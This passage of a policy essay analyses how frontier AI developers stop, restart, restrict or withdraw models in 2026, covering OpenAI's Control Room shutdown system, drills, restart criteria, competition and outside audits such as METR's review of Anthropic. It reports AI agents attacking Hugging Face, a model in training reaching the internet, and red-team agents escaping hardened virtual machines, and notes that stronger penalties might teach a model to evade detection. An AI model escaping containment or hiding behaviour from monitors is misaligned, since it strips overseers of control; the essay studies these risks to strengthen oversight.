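If nobody has tested the stop and it works only half the time, the chance rises more than fivefold, to about 2.6 per cent, even though containment and monitoring have not changed.

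### What the 35 seconds measures

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), when OpenAI's monitoring finds a serious problem, it can pause the job directly by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next asks for output, the software that runs the model refuses if the job no longer has permission. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them afresh at every request. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

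The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours in September, because the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, and most of September's delay came between the alert and that decision. The table shows what the September timeline would have been with the new stop.

| Case | Breach to alert | Alert to decision | Decision to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened on September 20 | 12 minutes | Most of 2.5 hours | The rest of the 2.5 hours | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
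| New stop; staff use the full 30 minutes to decide | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 43 minutes |
| New stop; staff decide as soon as they acknowledge the alert | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | About 16 minutes |
| New stop; fully automatic | 12 minutes | None | 35 seconds | About 13 minutes |

With a fully automatic stop, nearly all the remaining delay is in detection. In a large experiment where 10,000 agents each take one action every 10 seconds, they take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and about 750,000 in 13 minutes. Cutting detection from 12 minutes to 6 would help much more than cutting the stop from 35 seconds to zero.

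OpenAI says it now stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A breach of this kind happened in September.

Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Engineers call this failing closed. A model therefore can't keep running by disabling the system that would stop it, but any fault in Control Room will also halt legitimate research. This is a good trade-off for research, where an interruption mostly costs money, but it would be a worse one for a model that an emergency service relies on. OpenAI runs its public services on a different, more centralised system, which has its own means of taking models offline.

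The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 that calls for work on such a switch for the most advanced models, with regular tests.

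Stan reports that experts doubt a switch is enough. Large models run in data centres around the world that are built to survive the loss of any one part, and a company may not control all of them. Control Room partly solves this by withholding permission to generate output, which doesn't require shutting down any data centres. But it works only on jobs that request its permission, so it can't stop a stolen copy. Regular checks, as in Newsom's order, may matter more than who holds the switch. In September, OpenAI had the authority and a mechanism to stop its model, but the mechanism failed.

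### Restarting, and why OpenAI abandoned one run

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparedness for recursive self-improvement, described a broader pause on X, writing that "all inference" for those models had stopped. A developer should use one exact description of a pause so that staff know whether they may still ask the model a question that needs no tools.

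| | July and August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The attack on Hugging Face, then a possible Critical rating for Astra | A model in training reached an outside chatbot |
| What stopped | Research inference with code execution or internet-capable tools; then two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models |
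| Condition for restarting | A review of each workload under new security requirements | Proof that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming |
| When work resumed | In stages; the largest run was still on hold on August 18 | October 1 |

OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the September incident. It planned a new training run with more work on alignment, TechSpot reports. The model had misbehaved even though the existing training signal correctly penalised the behaviour.

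If a model develops a dangerous tendency during training, the developer has good reason to start again, because more of the same training would give little assurance of a different result. A stronger penalty might remove the behaviour, but it might also teach the model to avoid detection, and monitoring couldn't show which had happened. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would cost less than starting again, but the developer would have to show that the tendency had not developed before that point. If it can't, it should abandon the run. A new run may still produce a similar model if the training method is similar.

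OpenAI said it would resume after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done additional red-teaming. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, quotes a looser condition, that the company would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards were in place. This is looser because an auditor can't check managers' confidence the way they can check whether someone closed a gap and tested the repair.

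Work resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had built offline environments for training and evaluation, put several layers of isolation around them, and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries. These red-teaming agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

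The red-teaming could find serious faults, but it may have missed some. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Training had resumed three weeks earlier, so the public could not consider these findings before the restart.

The published restart conditions also left out the automatic stop. OpenAI described its network repairs in detail, but on the failed shutdown it wrote only, "We are addressing these operational gaps." It announced Control Room nearly six weeks after training resumed. Parts of Control Room may have been working by October 1, but the restart conditions did not require it. The part of the process that failed for two and a half hours should have had its own restart condition and a successful test.

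OpenAI expects it will have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. If it does, having settled the restart conditions in advance would save time and argument.

### Restricting, rolling back or withdrawing a deployed model

A developer whose model is already in use has several ways to reduce the risk without cutting everyone off.

| Action | When it fits | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature, such as web access | One ability causes most of the risk | They lose some functions |
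| Limit access to vetted users | The danger comes from misuse by a few people | Most lose access; critical services can continue |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The fault is new and the old version is safe enough | Their software may behave differently |
| Withdraw the model | No version or restriction makes the risk acceptable | They need a substitute immediately |

How quickly a developer should withdraw a model depends on the harm. Suppose a service gives clinics 50,000 answers a day, and its developer discovers a fault that makes 1 in 10,000 seriously harmful, or 5 a day. If an overnight withdrawal would cause delays that seriously harm 20 patients, and a two-day changeover would avoid those delays, the changeover is better even though it allows about 10 more harmful answers. But if the fault let anyone obtain instructions for making a pathogen, the developer should cut off public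 access at once. It could keep the clinics connected for two days by vetting their accounts and blocking questions unrelated to care.

Rolling back to an earlier version works only if the developer has kept that version ready and has enough computing power to run it for all users. The developer should also check that the earlier version doesn't have a worse fault that the new one fixed.

A developer can't always choose when to withdraw a model. The Commerce Department set the date for the two models that Anthropic had to withdraw on June 12, 2026, and any notice period Anthropic had promised customers would not have bound the government. For the 19 days until the models returned, customers who had built products on either one had to switch to another model or do without. A company that needed two weeks to test a replacement would have used it for only five days before the originals returned.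 Nobody had published the conditions for their return, so customers couldn't tell whether switching was worth the work.

Customers need their own plans for the withdrawal of a model. A hospital should know which of its tasks depend on the model, have a tested substitute, and keep staff who can do the most urgent tasks without AI. The developer can help by recommending a substitute for each model, warning customers about differences in behaviour, and letting them practise switching. When the withdrawn model comes back, customers should be able to return to it gradually, because a second sudden change can cause as many errors as the first.

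### Why nobody can recall open weights

None of these actions works once a developer has published a model's weights. Each download is a complete copy that runs on the user's computer, and the developer can't disable it, update it or see what the user does with it.

The developer can withdraw the licence, delete the official download page and ask hosting sites to remove other copies, but none of this erases files that people already have. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent delete it on request, 10 copies remain, and any of their owners can share the model with thousands of others. The people most likely to keep a copy are those who want it for the purpose that worried the developer. Hosting sites can automatically recognise an exact copy, but someone who trains the model a little further produces a different file.

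Taking down published weights is still worthwhile because it makes the model harder for casual users to find. The developer should also explain the danger to companies that have built products on the weights, since most of them will want to switch. NIST suggests having a communication plan for this, and expressly includes open-source models. But the developer can't undo the release, so it can cease deployment "in a safe manner" only before it publishes the weights.

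A cautious developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, and publish the weights after several months without serious problems. This gives people time to discover faults that the developer's tests missed. The developer has to test separately for the effects of tools that people build later and for attacks that only become possible when someone removes the safeguards, because the waiting period doesn't cover these. It should not publish the weights unless it is willing to accept that anyone could permanently have access to everything the model can do without safeguards.

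Stolen weights create the same problem. If a developer halts a training run but leaves the latest checkpoint poorly protected, someone else could steal the model and use it. The steps for stopping a run therefore include locking the checkpoints.

### A drill for stopping and restarting

The September incident shows that a developer shouldn't count on a shutdown procedure until staff have practised it under realistic conditions. The table gives an example drill for a training run. The 15-minute alert and 35-second stop targets come from OpenAI's record and its announced system, and the rest are suggestions.

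| Task | Target | Responsible | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert | 15 minutes after the breach | Head of monitoring | Stage a harmless breach during a real run |
| Decide to stop | Automatic for a breach; 15 minutes for anything unclear | Engineer on duty | Send the alert at night, with no senior staff online |
| Stop all output | 35 seconds after the decision | Engineer on duty | Record when the last agent produces its last output |
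| Stop by hand | 5 minutes after the automatic stop fails | A second engineer with direct access to the machines | Disable the automatic stop without telling them |
| Cut network access and cancel credentials | 15 minutes after the decision | Head of security | Try to use the old credentials |
| Lock checkpoints and logs | 1 hour | Head of security | Ask someone on the training team to resume the run |
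| Tell affected organisations | 24 hours after identifying them | Incident lead | Send a practice message to an agreed contact |

Each role needs a named person and a deputy on every shift. The manual stop should not depend on the same software as the automatic one, because a single fault could then disable both. OpenAI concluded something similar from the July attack, writing in its technical report that security controls must be independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation.

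One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop will work reliably. If no trial has failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A developer therefore needs about 30 stops without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the stop fails less than 10 per cent of the time, and about 300 to get below 1 per cent. The developer can test the automatic stop on small jobs ten times a day and reach 300 in a month. Drills that involve people take longer to arrange, but weekly ones would reach 30 in about seven months. On the $200 million run, a half-hour stop costs about $42,000, plus the cost of repeating the work done since the last checkpoint, so the developer could afford a full-scale drill every month.

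The developer should write the restart criteria before it needs them, while nobody has a stalled run to defend. For a run that has breached its containment, they could require that:

- engineers have reproduced the failure in isolation, fixed it, and let people who did not build the fix try to defeat it;
- the automatic and manual stops have both worked in a drill on the same infrastructure;
- a search of earlier logs has covered every run with the same weakness;
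- the developer has decided, with written reasons, whether to continue the model, return to an earlier checkpoint or abandon it;
- the safety case explains what went wrong, including which of its assumptions was false;
- those affected have received enough information to check their own systems;
- work resumes in stages, starting with small runs and safety research;
- a named senior person outside the training team has approved the restart and can stop it again.

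The drill should also include the restart. The developer can give staff a file of evidence that fails to meet one criterion, for example because the log search skipped one environment. If staff approve the restart anyway, the developer has found a weakness in its procedure without putting a real model back online.

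## Competition and the cost of stopping alone

Stopping for half an hour costs a developer very little, but stopping for months costs much more because rivals can use the time to release better models and win over its customers. The developer bears most of this cost, while most of the people the stop protects are outside the company.

The total risk may also fall less than the developer hopes. Suppose a careful developer's models add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival's add 3 in 10,000. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 4 to 3 in 10,000. But if the rival takes over the developer's customers and the risk from its models rises by more than a third, the total is higher than before. The rival's risk could also fall, since with less competition it may take more time over safety.

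### When a threshold holds by itself

In this illustrative example, two equal developers have both reached a threshold. If both stop, each loses $1 billion from the delay. If only one stops, it loses $6 billion in business and the other gains $2 billion. Each model that goes ahead also causes expected harm to both companies through lawsuits, lost trust and damage to the industry. The table shows one developer's result, in billions of dollars, for three levels of that harm.

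| Expected harm to each company, per model that goes ahead | Both stop | Only the rival stops | Only this developer stops | Both go on | This developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −8 | −4 | Go on, whatever the rival does |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −10 | −8 | Do the same as the rival |
| 8 | −1 | −6 | −14 | −16 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

When the harm is $2 billion, both developers continue development and lose $4 billion each, although they would have lost only $1 billion each by stopping. When the harm is $8 billion, both comply with the threshold without being forced to, because stopping is in each developer's own interest.

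At $4 billion, each developer will respect the threshold only if it trusts the other to do the same. If *q* is the probability that the rival secretly continues, the expected loss is 1 + 9*q* from stopping and 2 + 6*q* from continuing. Stopping is better only if *q* is below one third, so a developer must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will stop.

The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which would be nearly all the harm in a catastrophe. A law can make the developer take that harm into account. In the $2 billion case, a fine of more than $4 billion for continuing would make stopping the best choice whatever the rival did. A fine between $1 billion and $4 billion would make stopping worthwhile if the rival stopped too. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for a violation under California or EU law is too small to change either decision, although the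 European Commission can also order a model off the market.

### Is stopping alone a duty?

NIST's sentence on stopping development makes no exception for competition. A chemical company can't justify poisoning a river by saying its competitor would have done it anyway, and the same arguably applies to a developer whose model poses an unacceptable risk.

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, it argued that the least careful developers would set the pace if more careful ones paused. This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's public model already gives attackers the same help, holding back a second model prevents few attacks. But an equally dangerous model elsewhere doesn't make a developer's own model any less likely to escape from its network. A developer that can't contain its model should therefore stop even if nobody else does.

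Amodei accepts a duty to stop in one situation, writing that Anthropic would do so if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a very high bar, because a company can believe that safe AI is possible in general even when its own next model is unsafe.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all written frameworks in which their obligations can depend on what competitors do. Such conditions are reasonable where trust is the problem, as in the $4 billion case. A developer that promises to stop if its rival stops gives the rival a reason to stop, and it doesn't risk being the only one to lose business.

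If two developers each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can continue forever without breaking their word. Each developer also judges whether its rivals have met the condition, and gains from deciding that they haven't. A conditional promise would work better if it included a date on which both developers stop and evidence that each can check.

More than 1,100 people who work in AI signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for coordination backed by the US government, according to The AI Daily Brief.

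### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's proposals

Amodei's September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

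The second essay, on November 30, announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, which will now start in January at the earliest. Amodei distinguishes slowing down from stopping or pausing AI development, which he still calls "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible.

Six weeks is a substantial delay by the industry's standards. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and US companies are usually closer to each other than that. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, or about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

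The real delay will be somewhat shorter because smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a footnote by Amodei cited in Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. But Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests, and its pause on general releases was to last until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.

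Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a law would solve the problem in the $2 billion case for every company it covered. According to Lotz, Amodei wants the law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm.

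Critics doubt that Anthropic should propose the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the September proposals all benefit the company, which wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad, since a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still protect the public.

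Another criticism concerns what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's safety practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic is therefore racing to build superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. He thinks the spread of its safety practices doesn't justify this, because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. If he is right, a careful developer that stopped could reduce total risk by more than the risk from its own models, because it would also stop encouraging others to race.

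### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's leaders want to solve the competition problem by having every frontier developer observe the same limits. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal would require developers to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate.

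Pachocki supported the idea with previously private OpenAI figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of about 0.99, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, a drawback Pachocki accepts in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

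The proposal leaves the most important decisions open. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitoring check. The proposal also doesn't name anyone who would review the evidence or could order a pause. Until someone settles these points, a developer can support the proposal without having to change its plans.

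OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures also aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code and they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model divides a document into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, for a total of 700, and another divides it into 1,400 tokens with an average loss of 0.55, for a total of 770. The second model predicts the document less well, yet it would reach a limit of 0.60 per token first.

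A third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every model on the same hidden documents and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Progress after pretraining is harder to deal with. In a reply on December 4, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan warned that if developers limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This objection is serious because most of the year's worst incidents involved models acting as agents, an ability that reinforcement learning develops.

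Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also point out, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that a developer could cheat. A very capable model could probably do without the letter Z, but if it gave that letter zero probability, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would seem far less capable than the limit allows. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

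The other is overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but aren't yet using. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer that respected a limit for one year could then train as if it had three times the computing power. Progress would jump when the limit ended or someone broke it, and anyone who stole the new algorithms could use them in the meantime.

Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance. A delay gives researchers more time even if some of the lost progress is recovered later, and developers could also limit other kinds of training. This seems right, as long as nobody treats a limit on pretraining as a complete solution. Some outsiders suspect OpenAI of wanting common limits to gain time, according to a Chinese-language report from Tencent Technology. That could be true, but a limit with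 an independent judge would bind OpenAI too.

### The case against slowing down

Delay also has downsides for the public. Suppose AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, and the whole industry waits six weeks. The delay would then result in about 11,500 more deaths. If it is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it has to lower the chance of that catastrophe by at least 1 in 8,700 to prevent more deaths than it causes. It could well achieve this if developers use the time to improve their security, but probably not if they only wait.

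The other main objection is that China would gain, an argument President Trump made repeatedly in September 2026. On September 13, a day after Amodei's first essay, he acknowledged that AI needs some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He then called the campaign a "sick conspiracy" (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026) and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, 2026).

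Later that month, after OpenAI's second pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But the larger the lead, the less a short delay threatens it. The objection is much stronger against a pause of a year or more, which could use up the entire lead if Amodei's estimate is correct. A short delay to protect model weights may help preserve the lead, since a foreign government that stole them would catch up at once.

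Some business leaders agree with Trump. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so it would lose money in a slowdown.

Chinese state media described Amodei's proposal as an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). When each side suspects the other of seeking an advantage, neither is likely to be two-thirds sure that the other will stop. However, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in late September to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei praised a new incident-reporting hotline between the two countries. These measures don't limit development,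 but each government would need reliable information about the other before it agreed to a limit.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer, and safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A company may still decide on its own to slow down, and competitors may generally join in asking the government for new rules.

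On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers across the country.

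The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead or chair the other three companies' AI work, publicly supported Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

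To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement and didn't merely express similar opinions. Public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, particularly if nobody promised to slow by a certain amount or from a certain date. A specific agreement would be much riskier for the companies. The common limits that OpenAI proposes would be more useful for safety than a general statement of support, but unless a government imposed them, they would also look more like the agreement the plaintiffs describe. Even a public offer to stop if a rival stops could look like an invitation to agree.

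Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

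Hawley's concern is reasonable, since companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices or ways to keep out new competitors. A narrow waiver could reduce this risk by covering only named subjects, such as test methods and stopping conditions, and requiring a government official at the meetings and a public record of them. But a law that set the limits directly would be better, because competitors wouldn't have to agree on anything.

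### What the 2026 pauses show

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to pause in 2026. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again after a model in training got online. Anthropic said no specific incident prompted it to delay its next model, although its models had also broken into other organisations' systems earlier in the year. A company can therefore stop alone despite commercial pressure.

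The example with two developers suggests why OpenAI stopped. After an attack on another company, a developer can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers if it carries on as before, so stopping may be in its own interest. This explanation fits Anthropic's delay less well. Anthropic may have acted out of concern for safety, to show regulators and employees that it was serious, or both.

The cost may also have been lower than the companies feared. OpenAI describes its September pause as having "a real competitive cost", but Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, because prices move for many reasons and the delay didn't affect any product already on sale. It does show that a developer can announce a delay without its share price immediately collapsing, even 11 days after going public.

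All of these pauses were short or partial. They are good evidence that a leading developer will delay for several weeks, but little evidence of whether it would delay for a year or stop when a rival was about to overtake it. Extending Anthropic's delay beyond January would test its willingness to stop alone more severely, because the company would already have used up part of its lead.

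## Checking from outside whether the requirements are met

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, people outside the companies mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what had stopped and why. Some other requirements are easier to check. Anyone can read a developer's published thresholds, compare the dates of successive versions, and roughly estimate how much computing power a large model needed. Outsiders can repeat some tests, but usually only on the released version with its safeguards on. They see almost nothing of the developer's forecasts, its go/no-go decisions or its procedure for stopping a training run, unless something goes wrong and the developer describes it afterwards.

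### Six sources of outside knowledge

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

| Source | Access | Independence | Power to delay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whatever the developer prints | None | None | Developer |
| External audits | Records and staff, within an agreed scope | Depends on who picks the auditor and sets the fee | None, unless a contract or law gives it | Usually the developer |
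| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, staff and unreleased results | Partial, if the developer can end the access | None | Varies; METR took no payment for its November work |
| Government testing | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | High, but often needs the developer's cooperation | Only where a law gives it | Taxpayers |
| Incident reports | What the developer noticed and chose to describe | None | None, though they can start an investigation | Developer |
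| Whistleblowers | What one person saw at work | High, but the person may have a grievance | None | The whistleblower, if it costs them their job |

Of the outsiders discussed here, only governments can be given the power to order a delay, and many don't have it. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister confirms that the UK AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's rules, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop. A developer that expected a bad result could refuse the test, or hand over the model a few days before launch.

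Incident reporting is another of the ten gaps. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and whether they were adequate. Even a strict deadline can't make a developer report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took 12 days to discover that attack.

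### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The total was about six person-months, 50% more than the outside review of DeepMind's safety case.

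METR held about 15 interviews and saw data that companies normally keep private. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore checked Anthropic's records and reasoning more than its models.

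The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Other defensible methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

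METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration, and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest of these. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI explains 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

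Anthropic could be on either side of its threshold based on the published numbers alone, since the interval includes both 1.5 and 2.8. Most of the METR team still concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but they relied partly on evidence that readers can't see.

Outsiders can still test whether the conclusion is consistent with other facts. Cotra works at METR but did not join this project or see the unredacted report. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument starts from the fact that growth in computing power did not speed up. For overall progress to double, algorithms would then have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, the researchers' effective labour has to grow by the square of that:

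(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

New ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate for today to about 10. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The two figures are close, but this is only mild support because staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a slightly different model of research would change Cotra's estimate.

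### Why the August risk report understated the acceleration

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. The company's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

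METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 kept Anthropic within its own threshold, but it is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The company's public statement matched its central estimate and left out the uncertainty. A developer that compared its worst plausible estimate with the threshold, as the EU Code requires of signatories, would have said in August that it could not rule out having crossed it. OpenAI said this about Astra the same month.

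METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report cited a staff survey whose problems included its sample size and question wording, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later METR found a large acceleration of this kind. METR had identified the right weakness but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

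Reviewers can catch this sort of problem only if they see both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report. Anthropic gave METR drafts of both for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's March review (2026) of a later report on sabotage also summarised the redactions. But the February report left out evidence without formally redacting it, so METR had no redactions to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving this out was appropriate. A reviewer's contract should cover omissions as well as redactions.

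### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

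This reason is serious because, if Anthropic has found better ways to train models, publishing them would speed up the race that the assessment was meant to measure. But the redactions also serve the company's commercial interests, and nobody outside can check whether each one was necessary.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked for the full report on November 27. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that the case against publishing the report does not justify refusing to show it to a committee in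 private.

Byrne is right about the principle, but in practice every extra reader of the hidden evidence gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. It would be better to send the evidence to a government body with secure premises and technical staff than to a committee's email account. Members of Parliament could then ask that body whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

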